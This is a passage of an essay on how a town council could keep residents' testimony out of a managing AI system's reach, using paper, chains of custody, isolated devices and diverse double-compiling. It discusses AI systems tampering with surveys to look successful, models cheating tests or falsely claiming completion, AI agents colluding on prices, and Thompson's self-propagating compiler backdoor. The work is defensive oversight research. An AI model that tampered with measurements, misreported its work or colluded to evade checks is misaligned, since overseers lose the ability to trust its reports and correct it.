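Suppose the managing system has a model that predicts the council's next survey under each plan it considers. One plan shortens the clinic's queue and another falsifies the answers, and the model predicts "very good" for both. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, examines whether anyone could tell the two kinds of plan apart by looking inside the model. The model reaches the two predictions in different ways, so there may be a method for distinguishing them. ARC would like to prove that such a method always exists, but it puts the chance that some version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering at perhaps 20 percent.

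Its best illustration of how the hope could fail comes from number theory. Fermat's test for whether a number n is prime picks a random smaller number a and checks whether dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a. Primes always pass, and nearly all other numbers fail. The exceptions, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560, one less than 561.

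Carmichael numbers, such as 561, are composite but pass Fermat's test, so a person who had only that test could not tell them from primes. She might still make few mistakes with numbers picked at random. But if she asked a computer for a number that passed the test and also had some property that is rare among primes and common among other numbers, she might well get a Carmichael number. Similarly, a search for plans that lead to favourable surveys will tend to find ways to tamper with the surveys if tampering is easier than giving people good lives.

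Better tests for primes exist. Some use the fact that if n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, and 67² is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 can't be prime. ARC knows of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms are impossible to tell apart. But it notes that people used Fermat's test for a long time before anyone found a test without such exceptions, and that having the first test doesn't automatically lead to a better one. Similarly, if the system can fool a council's survey, a better survey may be possible in principle, but the council may have no idea how to design it.

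If no general method exists for detecting tampering, examining the model won't reveal it. Training the model to answer honestly won't either, because the model would have no efficient way to work out whether tampering had occurred. The council would then have to design its measurements so that faking a good result is harder than achieving one. It could try to do this by collecting some testimony by hand.

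Work on detecting tampering in practice is also unfinished. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four text datasets in which several measurements can all indicate success, either because the desired outcome occurred or because of tampering. Overseers have reliable labels only for cases where they understand what the AI did, and a detector has to generalize from these to cases they don't understand. The team saw significant room for improvement in both the detection methods and the datasets. Similarly, a council has reliable labels only for the residents it has visited in person.

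### Decline without an adversary

A testimony channel can also fail when no AI system tampers with anything. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, like the economy, depend on human labour and cooperation. Citizens pay taxes, staff the army and the civil service, and obey the law without constant force. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can become more independent of them. If AI provided both the revenue and the staff, the same could happen to any government. Elections and oversight boards might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems what the law meant, and any review of an AI decision would depend on more AI. At the extreme, institutions would "route around human input as a source of error or delay".

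Ruth's council could reach that point even if the system never altered an answer. In the first year, councillors read every card. By the third year the managing system can predict the results to within a point or two, so the council halves the number of interviews and doesn't replace the clerk when she retires. Residents notice that their answers change nothing and stop opening the door. The channel still satisfies the adapted definition of independence, because the system hasn't changed what anyone's testimony conveys, even though there is very little testimony left and hardly anyone reads it.

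*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar cycle. Institutions bypass human judgment because it is expensive, and each time they do, people lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to contest the next decision. The paper's theory predicts that citizens will eventually lose their power permanently, even though they can still vote. Nobody has observed this outcome, and a council that notices the decline early could respond by hiring another clerk.

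Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions will reliably correct one another, so courts or newspapers might not make the council keep its survey going. They argue that the links which let one institution improve another also let it do harm. For example, if residents lose their jobs to AI and the town supports them with payments, the payments replace lost income but make residents dependent on the people they might need to complain about.

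This version of the argument barely depends on the second and third premises, because people hand over the contact points to save money, whether or not the managing system aims for good reports or searches for overlooked contact points. This also makes the first premise truer every year. The remedy has to be different too, since better seals on the envelopes don't help if nobody uses the channel. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A council could likewise publish how many of its decisions changed because of something a resident said. If that number fell to zero, the survey would be useless even if nobody had tampered with the cards.

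### The system that wants honest answers

Suppose the developers have succeeded in building a managing system that promotes the residents' welfare, works to keep their reports accurate and would never alter a card. It can still make Ruth's testimony less informative just by looking after her.

Before the interview, the AI system explains that the wait is nine weeks because two doctors have left. The explanation is true and considerate, but Ruth, who was going to complain, now says that things are "good, considering". The system asks mostly about problems it can fix, so the council learns a great deal about late deliveries and nothing about whether residents would prefer a different system. It stops asking about loneliness because the questions upset people. It helps those who complain first, which is reasonable, but as a result the residents the council hears from most often have had the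 best service. A clerk who compared the recordings with the records would find no errors, because every answer is genuine and correctly entered.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a single system of this kind, devoted to human welfare and with no competitors or bad goal, could rationally end up leaving people with only nominal authority over it. This is because a welfare objective can give very little weight to the capture of human oversight. If Ruth is well fed, healthy and content, losing any real say barely lowers her measured welfare. This depends on what the objective counts as welfare. If Ruth cares about being able to object and be heard, an objective that measured her welfare properly would count that loss too. But someone would have to find out how much she cares, and in her town the obvious way is to have the system ask her.

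*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) helps to separate two harms. A person who relies on an AI adviser may lose the power to pursue her aims even though they stay the same, or her aims may change while she keeps that power. The paper's formal model covers the first harm and leaves the second to future work. It compares what she could have achieved alone, judged by her original aims, with what she can expect to achieve once she relies on the adviser. In the first case, Ruth still wants a quicker appointment and will tell anyone who asks. The second resembles adaptive preference, which a more independent interviewer would not correct.

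Reliance doesn't always do this kind of damage. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, points out that deferring to an assistant isn't in itself a problem or a sign of disempowerment. Ruth may leave her appointments to the system because it is good at making them. But her answers may look the same to the council whether or not her reliance has done this damage.

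### How well the premises hold up

In Ruth's town, the first premise is true if any contact with the system counts. But the argument only works if the contact lets the system change what the council learns without leaving evidence, which is rarer. The system that delivers the clerk's blank notebook doesn't know what Ruth will say. The robot that carries her card could lose or swap it, but her receipt and countersigned copy would expose that. ARC suggests using many redundant sensors and deliberately attacking them to learn how they fail. The council could similarly send the same answers by several routes, but this only helps if the routes can fail separately. If each of five routes independently has a 10 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that all five are is 1 in 100,000. If one managing system runs all five, that chance could be close to 1 in 10.

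Whether the second premise holds depends on how developers train the system and what the council pays for. A system trained to predict what residents would tell an independent interviewer would score worse if it flattered the council. But there are already signs that training can create pressure to report success. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites developers' own tests on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. We can infer little from these rates about ordinary work, since no honest success was possible. But a council that demands 95 percent satisfaction in a town with too few doctors is setting a similar task. A system rewarded for finding complaints may instead always find something wrong, as Christiano's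 sceptical auditors did.

As for the third premise, a system can exploit overlooked weaknesses without looking for them. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider AI agents that do safety research, leaving aside deliberate sabotage. They argue that when developers train agents on human approval, the agents' remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The same could happen with surveys. If councillors object to every leading question they notice, only the bias they miss will remain. The point is serious, especially for questions on which human judgment is already unreliable, such as whether a whole town is doing well.

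Detecting interference may nonetheless be easier than preventing it. ARC finds it hard to imagine a human rebellion in the modern world succeeding without leaving a trace. Suppose the system raises the favourable share in a survey of 1,000 people from 60 to 70 percent by altering 100 answers. If each alteration has an independent 2 percent chance of being detected, the chance that none is detected is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. The council also doesn't need to know how the system did it. ARC notes that an overseer only has to judge whether a set of records might result from tampering, and can apply a very cautious standard. For a council, though, such a standard makes sabotage by false alarm easier.

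The calculation also assumes that the system has to make 100 separate changes. It might need only one if it can delete 150 discontented residents from the register before anyone draws the sample. ARC also worries that a system that took over completely could erase the evidence afterwards. A world where only the balance of physical power stops the most capable systems from tampering also seems dangerously unstable to ARC. Detection therefore has to come early, while people can still act on it.

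The fourth premise is most convincing for checks that depend on understanding the system. An expert who looks for forged handwriting has to keep up with improvements in forgery. A resident who compares a card on the wall with her own copy doesn't, and the comparison works the same way when a newer system carries the card. It fails if the system gains access to the copies or if residents stop coming, but not merely because the system gets better at designing factories. Christiano's characters lose track because they respond to each failure with a more elaborate apparatus, which machines build and maintain. Simple checks avoid this but cover less, since they can confirm that Ruth wrote "nine weeks" but not that the council asked the right question.

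Scientists usually correct errors by trying again. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this may not work for the alignment of very powerful AI, where one mistaken assurance could be catastrophic. Errors in an ordinary survey are easier to correct. If the council discovers in March that January's results were wrong, it can repeat the survey in April, unless the managing system has made that impossible in the meantime.

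The argument gives good reason to think that a complicated channel will lose its independence if nobody maintains it. It doesn't show that every channel must, because the third and fourth premises need not hold for a small channel with simple checks, as long as people keep using it and the system cannot override them by force.

### Competing AI systems as checks

The gap that matters may be between the systems that tamper and all the others, since, as ARC points out, the contest need not be between people and AI. The council could hire AI systems from rival companies to check the managing system's survey, much as a firm hires outside auditors. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity has historically been resilient because it had many parts that failed in different ways. Several competing AI systems might restore some of that variety, if they also fail in different ways.

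Much of the evidence suggests that AI models' errors often aren't independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded others, it tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

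Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models as judges of which of two responses was better. They converted the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) had an average error correlation of 0.56. By this formula, they were together worth about 1.4 independent judges. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among older models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

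Suppose Ruth's council uses three AI checkers, each of which misses 10 percent of falsified answers. If their errors were independent, only 0.1 percent of falsified answers would get past all three. With a correlation of 0.56 between each pair, any two would both miss 0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 6 percent, so the second checker would miss about 60 percent of what got past the first. Between about 2 and 6 percent would get past all three, which is better than 10 percent but much worse than 0.1 percent.

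The range is that wide because pairwise correlations don't determine how often a whole group fails together, as Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. If every model in a group gets a question wrong, no vote among them and no rule for choosing one of their answers can get it right. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2 percent. With only 17 such problems, the true rate is uncertain, and Chen's interval runs from 3 to 8 percent.

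Some findings are more encouraging. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between the deviations of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, while a group of weaker models deviated in nearly the same way. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. Two reviews by the model that had produced the work found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7 percent. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. Song also had to discard one set of reviews because he couldn't confirm where they came from. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with small, openly available ones,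 and that adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On one of their two test sets, however, the three leading models from different companies gave the more accurate majority vote by themselves.

All of these studies used tasks with known answers, and none tested whether different AI systems would miss the same distortion in people's testimony. They probably sometimes would. If several models have learned from similar text to take a frightened resident's "good" at face value, they will all rate the managing system's summary of her answer as correct.

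AI systems might share interests as well as mistakes. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites a report by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, about a business simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to the agents it was supposed to compete with. The AI systems in Ruth's town could all benefit from a contented council, as sellers all benefit from high prices. Christiano expected the systems in his story to compete constantly in ordinary ways, but to tend towards deceiving people where that suited many of them, perhaps without any explicit agreement. When a reader asked why some inspector AI wouldn't expose the others to collect a reward, he answered that it would if it could explain the danger in terms people understood, but that he had assumed a plan too complicated for that.

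Human institutions have rules against collusion that might help. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends separating the people who operate AI agents from those who oversee them, so that a team that tunes agents for performance doesn't also decide what counts as collusion. It also recommends rotating the models and the overseers, as some regulators rotate their staff. The council could choose the checking system itself and replace it without notice. Rotation helps less against shared mistakes, because the replacement may make them too. Separation gives little protection if the checking system runs on the managing system's computers.

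Rival systems are most useful to the council when they report something that people can check for themselves. For example, if a system reports that flat 12 is occupied although the register lists it as vacant, someone can knock on the door. But when a system reports that residents are less happy than the survey indicates, the council has to decide which AI to believe.

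## Paper written and carried by people

People can read paper without a machine, so a witness can check for herself what her statement says. She can't do that with a database entry, because whatever appears on her screen comes from the system that stores the entry. Paper is also harder to alter in bulk. Anyone who controls a database can change ten thousand answers with one command, but to change ten thousand letters, someone has to get hold of each one, write a convincing replacement and put it back. If people doubt the first count of the answers, they can go through the same letters again, as officials do with ballots.

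These advantages are smaller in Ruth's town than elsewhere. Altering letters is slow for a burglar but much faster for a managing system whose robots carry all of them. Recounting letters is also less exact than recounting ballots, because two people who sort the same letters into themes often disagree, as the trial of the Consult tool showed. And being able to read the sheet protects Ruth only if she reads it.

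### From a blank sheet to a reader

Suppose the council wants a written statement from Ruth and wants to keep the managing system away from it. She can use blank paper from a mill the system runs, but not forms the system prints, because it could print a question about the clinic in one district and about the parks in another, or add a faint code that identifies each household. The clerk can instead write the question by hand or make copies on a hand-cranked duplicator.

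Ruth writes in ink, numbers her pages and draws a line through the empty space at the end so nobody can add text there. She keeps a carbon copy, which the clerk signs. The clerk carries the statement to the town hall on foot, because a van driven by the system could arrive late or stop on the way.

From here the council needs a chain of custody, a record of everyone who held the statement from when it was written until it was read. At each handover both people sign and write down the time and the number of envelopes. If 40 envelopes leave Ruth's street and 39 reach the town hall, the council knows who was carrying them when one went missing. The signatures don't show what the carriers did with the envelopes between handovers, so it helps if two people with no particular loyalty to each other travel together.

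According to Chicago IP Litigation's *Northern District of Illinois Sets Highly Sensitive Document Rules* (2021), a US federal court required parties to file the most sensitive documents on paper, in two copies in separate sealed envelopes. The judge's order had to name the people who could see them. A council that followed this rule could keep the second envelope in a different building, so a forger would have to reach both envelopes and make the same change to each copy.

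The statement will probably spend longer in storage than anywhere else. A cupboard with two ordinary locks, and a different person holding each key, is better than a strongroom whose door the managing system opens. People also have to do the reading themselves, and they can easily give this up by accident. For example, a councillor who photographs a letter so she can search it later has created a contact point.

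Finally, the readers tally the answers on paper and announce the totals aloud at a public meeting before anyone types them into the town's network. Otherwise the system could change the total that councillors use without altering any letters.

### Whether people check what a machine prints

Many residents would rather talk than write, so the council will be tempted to let a machine take down what they say and print it for their approval. The best evidence on how well this might work comes from elections. With a ballot-marking device, a voter makes her choices on a computer, which prints a paper ballot for her to check before she puts it into a scanner. A rigged device could show the right choices on the screen and print different ones. Only the voter could catch this, because a recount would rely on the same incorrect paper.

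In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues tested whether voters notice misprinted ballots. They set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in 2019, and told 241 participants that the study was about the usability of a new type of voting machine. The ballot had 13 races from the city's most recent midterm election, and the machines misprinted one of them on every printout. An observer noted who looked at the printout for at least two seconds. Some groups got no prompt to check the printout, and others got one of six prompts.

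| What voters were given | People | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker about the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 91 | 40% | 6.6% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 6.7% |
| A spoken reminder at check-in | 30 | 47% | 6.7% |
| After printing, a statement that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| After printing, a question about whether they had reviewed each selection | 31 | 39% | 13% |
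| A list of candidates to vote for, and the statement about the official record | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, and the question about reviewing | 21 | 95% | 86% |

The sign did not help, and 11 of the 30 people who walked up to it never noticed it. Prompts given after the ballot was printed worked better. The statement about the official record got nearly everyone to look at the printout, but only about one in six of those who looked reported the error, about the same proportion as with no prompt. Reporting became common only among people who also had a list to compare the printout with. These groups were small, and the increase in reporting was statistically significant only in the second of the two groups with lists.

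Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, ran a similar experiment with 108 people in the Houston area and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Only 25 of them examined the printout, but 19 of those 25 found at least one change. They argue that voters are able to check a ballot but mostly choose not to. Among voters who were reminded by text at the start and end of the ballot, and by a poll worker before voting and after printing, 44 percent examined the printout, compared with 2 percent of those who got no reminder. Voters also checked shorter ballots more often, with 33 percent examining a ballot of 5 contests and 14 percent one of 40.

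The two experiments seem to differ on how often people notice errors once they look. Most of the difference is probably due to whether people had a list of candidates to vote from. Everyone in Houston had one. In Ann Arbor, 34 people did, and 23 of them reported the error, which is close to the Houston rate among those who looked. Some of the Houston printouts also had 40 percent of their choices changed, which ought to be easier to spot than one changed choice. So people who try to check can do so mainly when they have something written to check against.

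A small improvement in checking does little for security, while a large one can make an attack impossible. Bernhard and colleagues show this with a simple model, which also works for a survey. Suppose the managing system needs k false answers to survive, and that residents notice and correct a share d of the answers it alters. It then has to alter k/(1 − d) answers, and the council will hear

$$k \times \frac{d}{1-d}$$

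complaints. Take a survey of 1,000 residents in which 600 say life is good, and suppose the system wants 700, so k is 100. If residents catch 6.6 percent of the changes, the system has to alter 107 answers, and about 7 people complain. If they catch 86 percent, it would have to alter 714 answers, but only 400 are unfavourable to begin with. Even if it altered all 400, just 56 changes would survive, raising the favourable share to less than 66 percent, and 344 people would complain.

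Seven complaints in a thousand could easily be blamed on bad memory, and some residents would blame their own. In Ann Arbor, 44 people wrote in the exit survey that their ballot differed from their choices, and five of them added that it might have been their own mistake. Another voter answered, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right," when a poll worker asked about reviewing the ballot.

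The model also assumes the attacker chooses victims at random. Bernhard and colleagues point out that a real attacker could target voters who are less likely to notice the change, such as those who use large text or an audio ballot. A managing system that has handled Ruth's paperwork for years will know whether she reads what she signs.

### Writing a statement and approving one

When Ruth writes "I've stopped asking" by hand, no machine has turned her choice into text, so the record doesn't depend on her checking it afterwards. Any misspellings or omissions are her own. When she signs a statement that a machine has printed, the record is only as reliable as her reading of it. Both sheets carry her signature, so they look equally trustworthy in a file. A council that uses paper to protect testimony should therefore record who wrote each statement as well as who signed it.

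A printed statement may be harder to check than a ballot. A wrong candidate has a different name, but "no longer requests appointments" is so close to "I've stopped asking" that Ruth might accept it, or even think it an improvement. Nobody in these experiments had to judge a paraphrase. But people know their own troubles better than they know the candidates for minor offices. In Ann Arbor, when the machine changed one of the five prominent races at the top of the ballot, 14 percent of voters noticed without any prompt, compared with about 8 percent across all races. Ruth may likewise notice a change to her nine weeks more readily than a change to the rest of her account.

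Ruth can also write "nine weeks, gave up" on a slip of paper before she speaks to the machine, then compare it with the printout. Bernhard and colleagues tentatively recommend that voters similarly write down their choices at home. They had only tested random lists they handed out themselves, so the benefit of a personal list is a guess. Once Ruth has the printout, the clerk should ask whether she has checked each point, since reminders before voting made no significant difference in Ann Arbor.

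Some residents can't write by hand or don't write the town's language. Elections can accommodate such voters by reserving machines for those who ask. In Maryland, 1.8 percent of voters used one. An attacker would have to change a large share of those ballots to overturn a 0.5 percent margin. Even if voters caught only 6.7 percent of the changes, about 1 in 100 machine users would complain.

This arrangement protects the overall result better than it protects the people who use the machines. If a council wants to know how its blind residents are doing, limiting the number of machines doesn't reduce the harm that an altered statement does to that group. Letting residents choose a human scribe would be safer, though they would then have to trust the scribe.

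### Forged letters and missing bags

The managing system may have years of Ruth's forms to learn her handwriting from, so the council would be unwise to rely on spotting a forgery itself. The council can show Ruth the letter instead, because she knows what she wrote as well as what her handwriting looks like. If one letter in ten were forged, showing 30 randomly chosen residents their own letters would expose at least one forgery about 96 percent of the time, provided the residents checked carefully. They probably would, because a clerk would be at the door asking whether they wrote the letter, and they would have a carbon copy to compare it with.

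The system can easily distort testimony by losing letters. It only needs to know where they came from, so it doesn't have to open them. Suppose 1,000 residents write to the council and 60 percent say life is good. Of the 200 who live by the river, where the clinic is worst, only 30 percent say so. If the bag from the river district disappears, the favourable share rises to 67.5 percent among the remaining 800.

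Ordinary postal trouble is uneven in the same way. Before Denmark's general election in March 2026, the foreign ministry said it couldn't guarantee that postal votes from the Middle East would arrive in time because war had closed the region's main air hubs, according to The Straits Times' *Overseas votes in Denmark election may not arrive in time*. Votes from parts of Asia were also at risk. In September, the Swedish arm of the postal company PostNord fell behind with a record number of advance votes. *Levering af brevstemmer i Sverige er forsinket på valgdag* (2026), a report in the Danish newspaper B.T., put the possible delay around Stockholm at four hours. PostNord said it had expected 5 to 10 percent more advance votes than last time but got closer to 20 percent more.

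That explanation is believable, but a managing system that delayed a bag on purpose could give the same one. The council usually won't be able to determine the motive. It can still limit the damage by counting the envelopes from each street before they leave and again when they arrive. If any from the river district are missing, the clerks go back there before anyone calculates a percentage.

### The cost of reading by hand

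A page of handwriting takes perhaps two minutes to read and classify. At that rate, one person needs about 33 hours for 1,000 one-page letters, and the total doubles if a second reader checks every one. A small town can manage this every year. But 50,000 letters would take one reader almost 1,700 hours, or roughly a working year. Consult and the experts who checked it needed about 24 hours for a similar number.

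The temptation to scan the letters will therefore grow with the size of the survey. People can still check the originals if they doubt the managing system's summary. But if nobody does, the council has paid for handwriting and carriers and still relies on the system's reading. Where money is short, a few hundred letters that people read in full are probably better evidence about the system than fifty thousand that it summarises.

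### Denmark after its postal service

A whole country can stop relying on paper without any attack, as Denmark has. PostNord, the national operator, delivered its last letter there on 30 December 2025, ending a tradition that began in 1624. Danes can still send letters. Most now go through Dansk Avis Omdeling (DAO), a private distributor that carries them along with newspapers, magazines and parcels, according to *Denmark's postal reform* from the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the international body for postal services.

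Letter volumes had fallen by around 90 percent since 2000, and by 2023 an estimated 95 percent of citizens used digital mail. That year the state compensated PostNord an estimated 150 million kroner for the cost of serving the whole country, or about one krone (16 US cents) for each of the 147 million letters Danes sent. A new law removed the requirement to appoint a national letter carrier from January 2024. The state kept specific duties for blind people, small islands and international mail, and the transport minister can appoint an operator if the market fails.

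Posting a letter in Denmark now usually starts online. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that customers would have to buy postage online or through an app, then take the letter to a DAO shop or pay extra for collection. PostNord removed its red mailboxes from the streets during the second half of 2025. DAO has been putting new ones inside its roughly 1,600 parcel shops, according to transportnyhederne.dk's *Danmarks i dag eneste landsdækkende brevomdeler sætter nye postkasser op indendørs* (2026). In Ruth's town, the managing system would run the app and perhaps the shop, so it would have a record that she had bought a stamp in the week of the survey.

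The handover went badly at first. B.T.'s *Klager over forsinkede breve er faldet fra 15.000 til tæt på nul* (2026) reports that DAO received about 15,000 inquiries about delays in January. Bank cards, driving licences and post for elderly people arrived late. DAO's director blamed a bottleneck in sorting. Machines couldn't read the addresses on many letters, so staff had to lay the letters on a lit table and read the addresses with the help of a camera. The company hired more people and ran three shifts, and by July, he said, complaints were close to zero. The banks' trade association, which had called the delays a nationwide problem, had also stopped hearing about them.

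Handwritten envelopes were presumably among the letters that the machines couldn't read. If so, people gave them more attention than printed ones, and they arrived later as a result. They also passed under a camera. DAO had no reason to misuse that camera, but in Ruth's town it would be a contact point that recorded which residents had written to the council by hand.

Customers can also lose control over who carries their letters. B.T.'s *Københavns Kommune stopper brug af Dao til omdeling af breve* (2026) reports that Copenhagen's city government decided to end its agreement with DAO from the end of August 2026 because it wanted to be able to check its suppliers and ensure decent pay and conditions throughout the supply chain. For the time being, each department has to find its own carrier. The city was concerned about workers, but a council that wants a chain of custody also needs to know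 who those workers are.

Even a vote on paper may begin with a digital message. Sweden's national election authority, Valmyndigheten, announced in *Snart kommer röstkortet* (2026) that about 6.5 million of 8.6 million poll cards for the 2026 elections would go out digitally. If Ruth's council invites people to write through the town's network, the system can control who receives the invitation.

A survey doesn't need a national postal service. A clerk who visits 40 homes a day can deliver the question to 500 households in 13 working days and collect the letters in another 13. The council could pay for this directly and would know who carried the letters. This method is much harder to use for a whole country or in a hurry.

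### Courts and hospitals that went back to paper

In the summer of 2025, hackers breached the electronic filing system of the US federal courts, and several courts moved their sealed documents, which the public may not see, back to paper. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia explained in an order that the public needs direct access to its electronic records, but that this access makes the system easier to attack. The court concluded that the best way to keep the system open was to remove the secret documents, so it required lawyers to file all sealed documents only on paper and left everything else online.

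The US District Court for the District of South Dakota (2025) told lawyers to deliver non-public documents to the clerk's office by hand or by mail, not by email. Clerks still enter each filing in the electronic docket, with a placeholder where the document would be. Ruth's council could likewise publish a numbered list of the letters it holds without revealing their contents. It would also want a paper copy of the list, because the managing system could delete an entry.

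Other courts chose something in between or reversed their changes. The US District Court for the Central District of Illinois continued to accept sealed documents electronically but blocked electronic viewing, and it now generally mails its own sealed documents on paper. On 11 August 2025, the US District Court for the District of Maryland changed its rules to require paper for sealed criminal filings. Its *Standing Order 2025-05* (2025) allowed electronic filing again later that year under new procedures. The courts that announced changes handled only a small part of the federal judiciary's business, according to *Paper Filings Replace E-Filings*, a CNN report published in The Seattle Medium.

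It is hard to know how many leaks the paper rules prevented, but they suggest that an institution can return to paper within days if it limits the change to a small, sensitive part of its work. The courts were mainly trying to stop outsiders from reading documents, which is easier than what Ruth's council has to do. They could trust their own staff, buildings and post, and nobody suggested that the hackers also controlled deliveries.

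Moving everything to paper is more disruptive. The Cook County Circuit Court in Chicago switched to paper in late 2026 after a "cybersecurity incident", and Henderson (2026), in *'Cybersecurity incident' causes circuit court's paper-only switch*, told readers to expect delays. In February 2024, Romanian officials disconnected more than 100 hospitals from the internet to stop a ransomware attack that had infected 26 of them. Business Today's *No screens, no systems* describes doctors ordering tests and keeping records without their usual software. Most hospitals were close to normal within five days, and nobody reported deaths or serious harm to patients. But staff spent weeks entering the paper records into computers, and some data was permanently lost. Some doctors said it helped that digital records were fairly new, because staff still remembered the older methods.

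Newsweek's *Is beer the answer to AI cyberattacks?* (2026) asks whether habits like these could protect countries against AI-enabled attacks, after Britain, Canada and the European Commission all reported such attacks late in the year. Its main example is Asahi, Japan's largest brewer, which turned to handwritten paperwork, telephone calls and fax machines when ransomware crippled its ordering system in September 2025. Beer deliveries continued, but so slowly that sales at one Osaka shop fell by around 20 percent. Both Asahi and the Romanian hospitals used software alongside paper. Asahi's president said the company had used spreadsheets to ship beer, and a Bucharest hospital that took its laboratory results on paper also relied on Excel and other offline tools.

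## Isolated devices and archives

The hospital's spreadsheets kept working because they didn't need a network. Ruth's council could likewise record her interview on an isolated device, a machine with no network connection. While the machine stays disconnected, the managing system can't listen through it, send it new instructions or change what it has stored.

Disconnection removes only this live access. The system may still have designed the recorder on Ruth's kitchen table, run the factory that made it and loaded its software. It may also repair the recorder when the microphone fails. After the interview, someone usually has to plug a memory card into a computer to retrieve the recording. If that computer is on the town's network, the system regains access when there is testimony to change. The council can avoid this by playing the recording aloud to people in a room with no other devices.

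Losing live access is still a handicap for a dishonest system. It can't react to a budget vote that nobody had planned when the recorder left the factory, so it can interfere only through instructions it planted earlier. A simple recorder can hold only crude instructions, but a modern one may have enough computing power to run a small AI model that could pick out and omit "I've stopped asking" during the interview. Attackers have also breached isolated systems before, so the council shouldn't treat disconnection as a guarantee.

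### Why reading the source code isn't enough

The council could ask to inspect the recorder's software. Programmers write software as human-readable source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into the binary code the machine runs. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, argued in a prize lecture that reading source code proves little if the compiler can't be trusted.

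Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, began with a harmless example. Programmers write the C compiler in C, so each version of the compiler translates the next. Suppose they want it to accept "\v" as the symbol for a vertical tab, a character whose code number is 11. The old compiler rejects the symbol, so they put the number 11 into the source code and compile it once. The new compiler accepts "\v", so they can replace the number in the source with "\v". Every later version will still translate "\v" as 11, although the number no longer appears in the source.

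A backdoor can survive in the same way. Thompson altered the compiler so that whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added a password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration, which inserted both whenever the compiler translated a new version of itself. He could then compile the altered source once, install the result and restore the original source. From then on, the clean source would produce a corrupt compiler, which would add his password to the login program.

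According to Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. He had also altered the tool programmers use to examine binary code so that it hid the change. A corrupt compiler could make Ruth's recorder drop any sentence containing the word "clinic", and the council would find no such instruction in the recorder's source code. Thompson noted that he could have altered other tools, or even the instructions built into a processor, and that such bugs are harder to detect at lower levels of the machine.

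### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler describes a way to catch Thompson's attack, called diverse double-compiling. Suppose the council suspects a compiler, A. It has the source code s that A supposedly came from, and a second compiler, T, from somewhere else. The council then takes four steps:

1. It compiles s with A and checks that the result is identical to A. This is a control, because if A can't reproduce itself, a mismatch later on would mean little.
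2. It compiles s with T, which produces a new compiler, B.
3. It compiles s with B, which produces another compiler, C.
4. It compares C with A, bit for bit.

B will usually look different from A, because T translates source code in its own way. But if T translated s correctly, B does what s specifies, and so does A if it is honest. Both should therefore turn s into exactly the same binary code. If A contains a backdoor that isn't in s, C won't contain it, because A played no part in making C. Writing c(s, X) for the result of compiling s with X, the council is checking whether

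$$c(s, c(s, T)) = A.$$

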